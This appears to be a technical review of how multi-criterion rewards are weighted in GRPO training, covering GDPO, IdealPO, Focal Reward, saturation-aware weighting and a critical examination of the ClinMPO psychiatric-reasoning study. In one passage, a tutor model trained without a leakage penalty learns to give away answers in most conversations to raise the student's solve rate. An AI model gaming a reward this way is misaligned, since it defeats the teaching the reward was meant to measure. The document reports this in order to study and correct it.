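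Training used 51 cases. The model's accuracy at predicting outcomes rose from 71.79% to 79.49%, compared with 76.92% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had no training on the task. Scale AI reports a test set of 41 cases, but no whole number of correct answers out of 41 gives any of these percentages. They match 28, 31 and 30 correct answers out of 39. If the test set had 39 cases, the trained model got three more right than before training and one more than GPT-4.1.

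## Combining several criteria into one training signal

Most projects combine the criteria of a standard by adding up their scores. If answer $i$ scores $r_{ik}$ on criterion $k$, and the institution gives that criterion the weight $w_k$, the reward is

$$R_i = \sum_k w_k\, r_{ik}.$$

The weights should express the institution's priorities. Within a group, however, they often have little to do with which criterion drives the update.

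### Nominal and effective weights

Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_R$ gives the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_R}\sum_k w_k\,(r_{ik} - \bar r_k),$$

where $\bar r_k$ is the group's mean score on criterion $k$. If all the answers score the same on a criterion, it contributes nothing, whatever its weight.

Suppose the hospital gives a weight of 5 to calling an ambulance, 3 to asking about allergies and bleeding, and 1 to a reassuring tone. The policy writes four new answers to the man with chest pain. All four tell him to call an ambulance, none asks about allergies, and two are reassuring.

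| | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Asks about allergies and bleeding | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reassuring tone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, out of 9 | | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Advantage | | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Tone has a ninth of the total weight but determines the whole update. Raising the ambulance weight from 5 to 50 would not change the advantages.

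When several criteria vary, the influence of each depends on its weight multiplied by its standard deviation within the group, $w_k\sigma_k$. This product is its effective weight. If the criteria vary independently, criterion $k$ accounts for the following share of the variance in the reward:

$$\frac{w_k^2\,\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j w_j^2\,\sigma_j^2}.$$

A criterion with a weight of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an effective weight of 0.3. A criterion with a weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an effective weight of 0.5. The second criterion accounts for 74% of their combined weighted variance.

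A wider scoring scale has the same effect as a larger weight. In an example from *CorrGRPO* (2026), one reward with a large scale accounts for about 91% of the quantity that sets the denominator, although it is only weakly correlated with the others. The paper proposes computing the denominator from correlations, which do not depend on scale. This changes the size of a group's update but not which criterion has the most influence on it, because the numerator stays the same.

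Effective weights also change as the policy learns. If a share $p$ of the answers meets a yes-or-no criterion, the standard deviation of its scores is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 when half of the answers meet it and 0.22 when 95% do. Under a plain weighted sum, a criterion therefore loses influence as the share of answers that meet it approaches 100%.

Few projects check what their weights do. Ben Shoham, Perets and colleagues (2026), in *MedUPS*, trained models to predict the next clinical step in published reports of uncommon cases. A judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on four criteria, and the reward was

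$$R = \frac{3\,s_{\text{correct}} + s_{\text{specific}} + 2\,s_{\text{grounded}} + s_{\text{complete}}}{14}.$$

The accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 47.2% to 57.8%. The same general model judged answers in both training and testing. Ben Shoham and colleagues chose the weights in advance to favour correctness and grounding. They did not tune or vary the weights, and they acknowledge that the effect on the trained models is unknown. If all eight answers in a group name the right next step, that criterion's weight of 3 has no effect, and the other three criteria determine the update. This makes it less surprising that Gunjal and colleagues found equal weights did about as well as graded ones.

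### One weight between solving and teaching

A tutor that gives away the answer helps a pupil finish the exercise but teaches little. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, put a single weight $\lambda$ on this conflict. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as a mathematics tutor, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model playing the student. For each problem, the tutor held eight complete conversations of up to 16 turns, and each conversation received the reward

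$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + \lambda\,(r_{\text{ped}} - 1).$$

Here $r_{\text{sol}}$ is the share of the student's post-conversation attempts that are correct. The teaching score $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 if every judge accepts the conversation and 0 otherwise. One judge prompt checks for leaked answers and another for helpful guidance.

The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty for bad teaching. Suppose the tutor reveals the answer in one conversation and the student then always solves the problem, while in another it gives hints and the student succeeds 60% of the time. The rewards are $1 - \lambda$ and 0.6, so giving hints earns more if $\lambda$ is above 0.4. In a group containing only these two conversations, GRPO would make the same update for $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1.5$. If the judges accept or reject all eight conversations in a group, $\lambda$ has no effect and the update depends only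 on the solve rates.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the tutors on 500 new problems. A judge from a different model family checked for leaked answers, and a reward model not used in training scored the teaching.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (points) | Conversations that leak the answer | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| $\lambda = 0$ | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
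| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| $\lambda = 0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| $\lambda = 1.25$ | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |

Without the penalty, the tutor learned to give away the answer in nine out of ten conversations, and the student's solve rate rose most. A high solve rate immediately after the conversation is therefore weak evidence of learning. The lowest and highest weights in the table show a clear trade-off between solve rate and leaked answers, but the results in between do not change steadily with the weight. The tutor with $\lambda = 1$ leaked more answers than the one with 0.75, and the tutor with 1.25 had a higher solve rate than either. With only one model per setting, some of this may be chance. Because the weight alone does not predict how the tutor will behave, an institution would have to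 train at several weights and compare the results.

A single language model simulated all the students. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues did not test the tutors with children, and they acknowledge that only a later test on related problems would show real learning.

### Normalising each criterion first

Summing the scores before normalising also discards information. Suppose each group has two answers and the standard has two yes-or-no criteria. In one group, the first answer meets neither criterion and the second meets one, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another, the first meets neither and the second meets both, so the totals are 0 and 2. The second group contains the clearer improvement, but GRPO gives both groups the advantages −1 and 1. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves more generally that summing first maps many different combinations of scores to the same advantage.

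*GDPO*, which researchers at NVIDIA published in January 2026, normalises each criterion within the group and only then adds them up:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{ik}-\bar r_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{A_i - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon}.$$

The totals 0 and 1 still give −1 and 1, but 0 and 2 now give −2 and 2. The paper's figures are smaller because it uses a slightly different standard deviation. The second step divides every advantage in the batch by the same number. This stops the updates from growing as an institution adds criteria, while keeping the second group's advantages twice as large as the first's.

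The first formula is still a weighted sum, with $w_k/\sigma_k$ in place of $w_k$. Dividing by $\sigma_k$ cancels the effect of each criterion's spread, so every criterion that varies has an effective weight equal to its nominal weight. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had already proposed rescaling rewards by their variance for this purpose, after finding that GRPO could improve one objective at the expense of the others.

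Normalising each criterion separately does not recover all the lost information. *GDPO* gives an example with three answers, two of which meet only the first criterion and one only the second. All the totals are 1, so GRPO makes no update. With equal weights, the paper's own method makes no update either, contrary to what the paper states, because the normalised scores are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 on the first criterion and −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41 on the second, which add up to zero for each answer.

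The experiments used rewards that a program could check. The tool-calling task had rewards for correctness and format. The experiments also included mathematics problems, with one reward for the right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens.

| | Before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling accuracy, 1.5B Qwen | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tool-calling accuracy, 3B Qwen | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
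| Competition mathematics accuracy, 1.5B DeepSeek | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| Answers over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| Competition mathematics accuracy, 7B DeepSeek | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Answers over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

GDPO did better than GRPO in every row. On the competition problems, though, both methods shortened the answers but left the models less accurate than before training, GRPO considerably and GDPO less so. In a coding experiment with two rewards, GDPO's programs passed 1 to 3 percentage points more of the tests. With a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about equal and GDPO's programs had fewer errors.

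In the 7-billion-parameter runs, lowering the weight on length had little effect until it reached 0.25. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method. The length limit is much easier to learn than the mathematics, and the models met it almost completely early in training. Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer was a more reliable way to prioritise correctness over length than changing the weights.

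### Criteria that barely differ

Normalising each criterion separately brings back the near-tie problem. Suppose four answers range from dangerous to fully safe, and a reward model also scores their politeness.

| | Safety | Politeness | Advantage, summed first | Advantage, each criterion first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0 | 0.703 | −1.34 | 0 |
| Answer 2 | 0.33 | 0.702 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Answer 3 | 0.67 | 0.701 | 0.45 | 0 |
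| Answer 4 | 1 | 0.700 | 1.34 | 0 |

Politeness has almost no effect on a plain sum, because the politeness scores differ by only 0.003. GDPO scales those differences up to match the differences in safety, and the two criteria then cancel exactly. The published GDPO experiments were unlikely to reveal this effect, because rewards based on simple rules either tie or differ clearly.

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced both difficulties in *PEARL*, when training a mathematics tutor that guides pupils with questions. Their reward model grades each conversation on eight dimensions, including accuracy, leaked answers, guidance and emotional support. They found that averaging the eight scores let the dimensions with the largest variance dominate training, so they normalised each one separately. Because each score is an average of several criteria, it can differ slightly between conversations,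 so before normalising they rounded it to the nearest of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. In the table above, rounding would turn all four politeness scores into 0.7, and safety alone would determine the update. Small differences still matter near a boundary, where 0.799 becomes 0.7 and 0.801 becomes 0.9.

Chang and colleagues added the steps one at a time to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is larger than most institutions could train:

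| Reinforcement learning with | Average score | Avoids leaking answers | Guidance | Rounds per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the steps below | 88.6 | 74.1 | 91.2 | 16.7 |
| Separate normalisation | 91.0 | 84.7 | 92.8 | 16.4 |
| Rounding as well | 92.1 | 84.7 | 93.3 | 15.0 |
| A penalty for long conversations as well | 92.9 | 89.3 | 88.6 | 6.9 |

Separate normalisation helped most with leaked answers, a criterion that a plain average had neglected. The length penalty takes away only the part of a score above the lower edge of its rounding interval:

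$$\tilde r = \ell + (r' - \ell)\,\gamma^{\,N - N_{\min}}.$$

Here $r'$ is the rounded score, $\ell$ is the lower edge, $\gamma$ is a factor of at most 1, and $N - N_{\min}$ is the number of turns beyond the shortest completed conversation in the group. A score of 0.7 can fall towards 0.6 but never to 0.5, so a good long conversation still scores higher than a worse short one. When all the conversations round to the same score, however, their rewards differ only because of length, and normalisation scales that difference up to a full-sized advantage. This may be why conversations shrank by more than half and the guidance score fell.

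The reward model used in training also produced the scores in this table. Its judgements matched those of experienced teachers on 82% of 300 pairs of conversations, but on only 69% of the pairs that were close in quality. A separate grader, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the tutor an average score of 69.1 before training and 84.2 after. In blind comparisons, teachers preferred the trained tutor in 64% of cases and the original in 31%, but they preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to the trained tutor. Both evaluations tested the complete system, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from the way the criteria were combined.

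### EduAlign

*EduAlign* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) goes further and makes the weights depend on how much each objective still has to improve. Its standard for educational answers has three objectives: helpfulness (honest, accurate and responsible guidance), personalisation (fitting the answer to the learner) and creativity (offering new perspectives and ways to explore the subject).

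These objectives mean different things in different lessons. Personalisation may require simple words in a primary-school explanation and attention to prior knowledge in a secondary-school exercise. Song and colleagues therefore defined 330 scenarios, each a combination of subject, age group and type of task, and used interviews with experts to write a rubric for each. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote questions and answers for every scenario and graded them from 0 to 5 on each rubric item. It then revised the instructions for writing examples and the wording of the rubric, stopping after five rounds or as soon as the scenario's average grade no longer rose.

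The process yielded 12,390 graded examples. Song and colleagues added 15,000 weak answers from two small Qwen models and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Edu-RM, to write three whole-number scores for any answer. To test it, they had ten experts grade 500 examples and used the most common grade as the reference. They compared Edu-RM with a second version trained only on the first round of examples.

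| Correlation with experts | Pearson, before refinement | Pearson, after | Spearman, before | Spearman, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Personalisation | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Creativity | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Refinement improved agreement on all three objectives, though helpfulness remained the weakest. However, the test examples came from the refined pool, which gives the model trained on that pool an advantage. GPT-5 wrote these examples, so the test does not measure how well Edu-RM grades the policy's own answers.

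Edu-RM may be less reliable on other material. In *PEARL*, Chang and colleagues also tested InnoSpark-HPC-RM-32B, apparently an earlier version of Edu-RM. It agreed with teachers on 46% of their pairs of mathematics tutoring conversations, where guessing would give about 50%. However, that test compared whole conversations, whereas Edu-RM grades a single answer.

#### Credit for closing the gap

Song and colleagues call their training method Ideal-point Policy Optimization (IdealPO). It starts from the distance between the group's average scores and a perfect score of $M = 5$ on every objective. If $\mu_k$ is the group's mean on objective $k$, the remaining gap is $d_k = 1 - \mu_k/M$, and the loss for that objective is $d_k^2$. An answer's credit is the amount by which this loss would grow without it:

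$$c_{ik} = \left(1 - \frac{\mu_{-i,k}}{M}\right)^2 - d_k^2 \;\approx\; \frac{2\,d_k\,(r_{ik}-\mu_k)}{M(n-1)}.$$

Here $\mu_{-i,k}$ is the mean of the other $n-1$ answers. In this approximation, which omits a small squared term, the gap $d_k$ acts as a weight, so an extra point on an objective averaging 3 receives about four times as much credit as an extra point on one averaging 4.5.

The method averages an answer's credits over the $K = 3$ objectives to get $b_i$, and then reduces this figure if the answer is good on some objectives and bad on others. With $P_i$ as the sum of the positive credits divided by $K$, and $N_i$ as the size of the negative ones treated in the same way, the result is

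$$q_i = \left(1 - \lambda\,\frac{2\min(P_i, N_i)}{P_i + N_i}\right) b_i, \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

The factor is 1 if all the credits have the same sign and approaches one half if the positive and negative credits nearly balance. GRPO's usual normalisation within the group turns $q_i$ into the advantage.

Every answer in the following group has the same total score. The group averages are 4.5 for helpfulness, 3.5 for personalisation and 3 for creativity. The advantages shown for GDPO are the values before its batch step.

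| Helpfulness, personalisation, creativity | Total | GRPO | GDPO | IdealPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 3 | 11 | 0 | 0 | −0.80 |
| 4, 3, 4 | 11 | 0 | −0.59 | 1.34 |
| 5, 4, 2 | 11 | 0 | 0.59 | −1.12 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |

GRPO gets no training signal from this group. IdealPO favours the most creative answer because creativity has the largest gap, while GDPO favours the least creative one. Without the reduction for conflict, IdealPO's advantages would be −0.73, 1.36, −1.15 and 0.52, so nearly all the difference comes from weighting by the gap.

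#### Results at two sizes

Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters using GRPO, GDPO and IdealPO. All three methods used the same reward model and ran for 40 rounds, with eight answers to each of 128 prompts per round. Five researchers and doctoral students in educational AI then rated answers to 200 questions, mostly about schoolwork, that the team had collected from pupils. Two raters scored each answer from 0 to 5 without knowing which model had written it. Other language models graded three public tests, which use different scales. Each cell gives the 7B result and then the 32B result.

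| Training | Experts | EduBench | ELMES | EduValues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.77 / 3.84 | 8.09 / 8.44 | 3.22 / 3.61 | 3.58 / 3.79 |
| SFT | not rated | 8.09 / 8.71 | 3.52 / 3.79 | 3.66 / 3.81 |
| PPO | not rated | 8.35 / 8.64 | 3.27 / 3.75 | 3.72 / 3.90 |
| DAPO | not rated | 8.58 / 8.89 | 3.58 / 4.03 | 3.88 / 4.12 |
| GRPO | 4.31 / 4.44 | 8.69 / 8.85 | 3.73 / 4.11 | 4.03 / 4.13 |
| GDPO | 4.25 / 4.42 | 8.67 / 8.88 | 3.71 / 4.08 | 4.01 / 4.14 |
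| IdealPO | 4.40 / 4.56 | 8.85 / 9.00 | 3.90 / 4.36 | 4.10 / 4.18 |

IdealPO has the highest score in every column, and the experts also rated it highest on each of the three objectives. GRPO with a plain average of the three scores achieved most of the improvement, raising the experts' rating by 0.55 and 0.60 points. IdealPO's way of combining the scores added another 0.09 and 0.12.

The experts rated GDPO slightly below plain GRPO at both sizes. The difference is small and no runs were repeated, but the result does not support the idea that separate normalisation is better in general. One possible reason is that helpfulness was already above 4 when training began. Under a plain sum, an objective that varies little has little influence. GDPO removes that effect, so if seven answers score 5 for helpfulness and one scores 4, that one-point difference counts as much as a wide spread in creativity.

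Song and colleagues also removed each half of IdealPO in turn from the 7-billion-parameter runs. Without the reduction for conflict, the model scored 8.79 on EduBench and 3.69 on ELMES. Without the gap-based credit, it scored 8.64 and 3.73. Plain GRPO scored 8.69 and 3.73, so neither half alone beat it on both tests. The halves may work only together, or single runs may be too noisy to separate such small effects.

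IdealPO did worse on some tasks. On explaining a single point of knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter IdealPO model scored 3.42, below GRPO's 3.43 and GDPO's 3.48. ELMES also rates whether a lesson plan would work under normal teaching conditions. IdealPO training lowered this score from 3.6 to 3.1 in the smaller model and from 4.1 to 3.5 in the larger one. GRPO and GDPO lowered it too, so the cause is probably how the reward model scores lesson plans. No pupil was taught with these models, and Song and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether better-rated answers improve learning.

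### Weighting by the room for improvement

Two other methods reduce the weight of criteria that the policy already meets. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, estimate for each prompt how far the answers satisfy every item of a rubric, giving more influence to the answers with the highest rewards. If $P_k$ is this degree of satisfaction, from 0 to 1, the new weight is proportional to

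$$w_k\,(1 - P_k + \epsilon)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 2,$$

with a small constant $\epsilon$. If the answers satisfy one criterion to 90% and another to 50%, the second counts about 25 times as much. The method needs no additional grading, because it reuses the judge's scores for each criterion.

In tests with Qwen models of 7, 8 and 30 billion parameters, Focal Reward beat fixed weights in all 18 comparisons, counting the better of its two variants each time. On HealthBench, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 22.3% before training, 40.7% with the best fixed weights and 42.2% with Focal Reward. The gain was larger on criteria the model had found hard. On general prompts, the same model reached the required score on 47% of these hard criteria, compared with 39% under fixed weights, while the two methods did about equally well on easy criteria. Huang and colleagues also compared equal weights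 with weights chosen by GPT-4o. The average results differed by less than a point at every model size, another sign that nominal weights matter little.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, add the same idea to GDPO. They normalise each reward within the group and multiply its weight by $(1 - s_k)^\gamma$, where $s_k$ is the average of reward $k$ over the whole batch, as a share of its maximum. This can change the sign of an answer's advantage. Suppose an answer scores 2 standard deviations above the mean on a criterion that is 90% satisfied and 1 standard deviation below the mean on one that is 50% satisfied. With equal weights, GDPO gives it a positive advantage, but for any $\gamma$ above 0.43 the advantage is negative.

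When trained with rewards for correct and short answers, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 26.6% accuracy on five mathematics tests under this saturation-aware method, compared with 22.8% under GDPO. Its answers were also longer, averaging 459 tokens instead of 333, because the length reward lost weight as the model came close to satisfying it.

Training cannot always close the gap between the average and the maximum. If a reward model wrongly fails a third of good answers on some criterion, that criterion always seems to need work and keeps a high weight. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested a version of this by setting the length reward to zero for a random 30% of answers. Accuracy fell by 2.1 to 2.7 points with their method and by 5.9 with GDPO, so in this test at least, the extra weight on a faulty reward did less harm than they had reason to expect.

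A more serious danger arises with criteria that the policy nearly always meets because they are essential. Suppose seven of eight answers score 5 for helpfulness and one scores 0, the grade that Edu-RM's instructions reserve for clear misinformation or encouragement of dangerous behaviour. For creativity, the harmful answer scores 4, six of the others score 3 and one scores 2. All eight have the same personalisation score. The table treats this group as the entire batch and uses $\gamma = 1$ for the saturation-aware method.

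| Answer | GRPO | GDPO | IdealPO | Saturation-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, creativity 4 | −2.56 | −0.92 | 0.39 | 1.48 |
| Six good answers, creativity 3 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Good, creativity 2 | −0.28 | −2.32 | −2.65 | −2.38 |

GRPO strongly discourages the harmful answer. The two methods that weight each objective by its room for improvement make that answer more likely. The group's average for helpfulness is already 4.4, so helpfulness gets little weight and one extra point for creativity outweighs the failure. The weight on helpfulness would rise again if harmful answers became common enough to lower the average, but a hospital could not wait for that. Both papers state that their methods set no minimum for any objective. The methods therefore suit qualities that vary by degree, but a criterion such as asking about allergies before recommending aspirin needs a rule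 that no other score can offset.

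## Psychiatric reasoning in models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters

ClinMPO is a method for training small language models to answer psychiatric questions. It simply adds up the scores for its criteria and uses ordinary GRPO to update the policy. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters in *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*. They designed it for hospitals with confidential data and few specialists, so no psychiatrist has to grade answers during training.

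### Seven criteria and a reward model

Five psychiatry experts wrote the standard, which they called the Clinical Psychiatry Thinking Strategy. Five of its criteria concern clinical accuracy: the cause of the disorder, the symptoms, the examination findings, the alternative diagnoses and the treatment plan. An answer earns 2 points for each one it handles correctly and 0 otherwise. The other two criteria, clarity and organisation, are worth +1 or −1. The reward is the sum:

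$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{5} s_j + s_{\text{clarity}} + s_{\text{organisation}}, \qquad s_j \in \{0, 2\}, \quad s_{\text{clarity}},\, s_{\text{organisation}} \in \{-1, +1\}.$$

The total score ranges from −2 to 12. Lin and colleagues wanted clinical content to have more influence than presentation, and it accounts for 10 of the 14 points in that range. But each criterion spans two points, so an otherwise perfect answer with an unsafe treatment plan scores 10, the same as a clinically perfect answer that rambles.

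The first version of the paper, from February 2026, described a reward that deducted 2 points for each clinical error and raised negative totals to zero, to avoid training on mostly negative rewards. Negative rewards do no harm in GRPO because it subtracts the group mean, but raising them to zero gives the same reward to answers with different negative totals. The August revision has neither the deduction nor the minimum of zero.

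ClinRM, the reward model that applies the criteria, is a version of Qwen3-8B that writes its scores as text. It reads the question, the options, the reference answer and the policy's response. Its training examples came from 4,474 psychiatry articles published between 2020 and 2025, ranging from practice guidelines to case reports. OpenAI's GPT-5 turned the articles' findings into multiple-choice questions with explained answers. The examples also included answers altered to contain errors, such as a wrong cause or a muddled structure. The resulting dataset had 18,569 question-answer pairs, each scored on every criterion.

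Experts checked 1,857 of these examples against the source articles and found faults in 17%. The examples also contained none of the small policies' own answers, so ClinRM may miss mistakes that differ from the planted ones.

### Easier questions for training, harder ones for testing

To train and test the policies, Lin and colleagues collected a separate set of 8,849 psychiatric multiple-choice questions from six public medical datasets and gave them to 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-8B. The 7,112 questions that at least nine models answered correctly became the training set, and the other 1,737 became the test set.

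The team first trained each policy with SFT on the training set, using LoRA. They then ran GRPO from the SFT model on the same questions, with ClinRM's score as the reward and a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the SFT model. For comparison, they also ran GRPO from the same starting point with a reward that depended only on whether the policy chose the right option.

One test question describes a therapist who feels hostile towards a client because she reminds him of the wife he is divorcing. The correct answer, out of ten options, is to consult another psychologist about whether to continue. The untrained 8B model wavered between two other options and wrote that supervision was not on the list. After ClinMPO training, the model identified the problem as countertransference, a therapist's emotional reaction to a client, and chose the consultation.

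The table gives the share of test questions each model answered correctly.

| Model size | Untrained | SFT | GRPO, right option only | ClinMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 24.06% | 23.49% | 23.83% | 24.29% |
| 1.7B | 24.81% | 26.19% | 25.85% | 26.83% |
| 4B | 24.76% | 28.09% | 28.61% | 30.40% |
| 8B | 28.27% | 30.69% | 31.03% | 32.35% |

ClinMPO scored highest at every size. The 4B model improved most, scoring 5.6 points higher than the untrained model, 2.3 higher than SFT and 1.8 higher than GRPO with the simpler reward. At 8B, these gains were 4.1, 1.7 and 1.3 points. The 0.6B model gained only four correct answers.

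The team also grouped the questions by diagnosis and by clinical task, which gave 24 groups of at least 30 questions. The 4B ClinMPO model beat the untrained model in 20 of these groups and the model trained with the simpler GRPO in 17. The 8B ClinMPO model beat its counterparts in 17 and 16 groups, respectively. The gains therefore extended to more than one kind of question, although the groups overlap because each question counts once under its diagnosis and once under its task.

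As a human baseline, 300 senior medical students from Jining Medical University in China, all with formal psychiatry training, took the same test. Six students answered each question, and their average score was 30.85%. The 8B model scored 1.5 points higher, but this lead is smaller than the sampling error in its own score, about ±2.2 points. A published screenshot of the students' test shows questions in both English and Chinese, so language may have lowered their scores. Lin and colleagues present the students as an educational reference point and rely on specialists to judge the reasoning.

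The 8B ClinMPO model also ranked first among 31 open models and training variants, but the scores are close together. MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, scored 31.4%, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion scored 27.8%. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports 92.0% for MedGemma 27B and 67.5% for Llama 3.1 8B on questions from the American licensing examination that no panel had filtered. The gap between the two models is about 25 points on those questions but less than 4 on the filtered test, so a high rank on the filtered test is weak evidence of general medical ability.

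### The clinicians' review

Three clinicians compared the 8B model's answers to 521 randomly chosen test questions before and after ClinMPO training. They had the reference answers but did not know which version of the model had produced each response.

| | Better after training | Unchanged | Worse after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical errors | 48.94% | 28.79% | 22.27% |
| Clarity | 63.92% | about 33.6% | about 2.5% |
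| Organisation | 44.72% | 53.17% | 2.11% |

Presentation almost never got worse, but clinical errors increased in more than a fifth of answers. The untrained model tends to write out its reasoning, returning to definitions and revising its conclusions, which the clinicians marked down as repetitive and hesitant. The review did not include the SFT model or the one trained with the simpler GRPO reward. SFT on explained answers could have removed much of the rambling by itself, so the review cannot show how much of the improvement came from ClinRM.

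Lin and colleagues reply that the gains are not only in presentation, because test accuracy depends only on the option the model finally chooses. When training corrected a wrong answer, the clinicians' score for clinical accuracy rose by an average of 2.18 points out of 10, which is good evidence that the corrected answers also had better explanations.

Clarity, scored from −1 to +1, rose by 0.85 where training had corrected the answer and by 0.91 where the answer was wrong both before and after training. Training made the explanations of wrong answers clearer too, so a clinician using the model could not treat a clear explanation as a sign that the answer is right.

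### How well ClinRM matches the clinicians

The team also tested ClinRM on the same 521 pairs, counting only those in which ClinRM and the majority of clinicians each preferred one answer over the other. The last column below estimates how often a scorer would agree with the clinicians if it always chose the trained model's answer. These estimates come from the preferences in the previous table. For clinical accuracy, the estimate is 48.94/(48.94 + 22.27), or 69%.

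| | Pairs decided by both | ClinRM's agreement | Always choosing the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 205 | 71.7% | about 69% |
| Clarity | 152 | 100% | about 96% |
| Organisation | 72 | 97.2% | about 95% |

The near-perfect agreement on presentation is inflated because the trained model nearly always won. The result for clinical accuracy is no stronger, since its 95% confidence interval (65.5% to 78.2%) includes the 69% agreement achievable without reading the answers. ClinRM may be better than these results show, but it is hard to tell from a test in which one side wins so often.

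Leaving out ties also makes ClinRM look better than it is. The clinicians' average clarity scores differed in about 346 pairs, but only 152 pairs entered the comparison. The two counts combine the clinicians' ratings in slightly different ways, but ClinRM must have given equal clarity scores within many pairs that the clinicians could tell apart. Disagreement among the clinicians is unlikely to explain the gap, because they agreed well with one another, with coefficients between 0.63 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement.

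Each pair also contains one answer from the trained model and one from the untrained model, whereas in GRPO, ClinRM must rank answers from a single policy, which differ less. Lin and colleagues describe their result as agreement with a consensus and do not present ClinRM as equivalent to clinical expertise.

### Questions outside psychiatry

The team tested whether training on psychiatry had damaged the models' knowledge of other specialties, using 4,342 non-psychiatric questions from three medical benchmarks. Accuracy held steady or improved in most comparisons with the untrained models, but the 0.6B model became less accurate. It had answered four more psychiatry questions correctly after training, so the method gave it no worthwhile benefit overall.

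The 13-model panel had not screened these questions, so its filter cannot explain the improvements at larger sizes. But the questions were still multiple-choice, unlike a clinician's own. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from medical examination questions, the average accuracy of 12 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, with the largest drops in the two medically specialised models.

### How the choice of test questions affects the gains

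The test set consists of questions that at least five of the 13 panel members had failed, and the untrained Qwen3-8B was on that panel. Results selected for being bad tend to improve when measured again, even if nothing has changed (regression to the mean). The untrained model's score may therefore be too low for a fair comparison.

Qwen3-8B's answer affected where a question went only when exactly eight of the other 12 models were right. The question then went into the training set if Qwen3-8B was right and into the test set if it was wrong. If the test set contained 300 such questions, the untrained model would score zero on all of them, based on the panel's answers.

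A second run of the same untrained model would get some of the 300 failed questions right. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran an untrained Qwen3-8B twice on 200 mathematics problems, and 7.5% of the right-or-wrong verdicts changed. On 1,163 problems near the limit of the model's ability, 18.9% changed. If 18.9% of the 300 failures became correct, the score would rise by 57 questions, or 3.3 points, without any training. The actual gain at 8B was 71 questions. This explanation works only if the untrained model's reported score comes from its panel answers, because a score from a fresh run would already include the extra correct answers.

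Missing answers raise a similar problem. Qwen3-8B gave no usable answer to 291 of the 8,849 questions, and these were counted as failures. If all 291 had been in the test set and training had only taught the model to finish its answers, it would have got about 73 right by guessing among four options. That is an upper limit, because the other panel models' results would have put many of these questions in the training set. Two other panel models answered even fewer questions, Grok-4 only a third and Mistral-7B 63%, so some questions may count as hard because models did not answer them.

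The 4B model had no vote, so regression to the mean does not affect its score directly. But it belongs to the same family as Qwen3-8B and probably makes many of the same mistakes. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) used one model to filter test sets and found that models built on the same pretrained model as the filtering model never rose in the ranking and could fall. The untrained 4B model scored no higher than the 1.7B model, as one would expect if the test were unusually hard for it. If so, any training that moved its answers away from Qwen's usual mistakes would raise its score, even without adding psychiatric knowledge.

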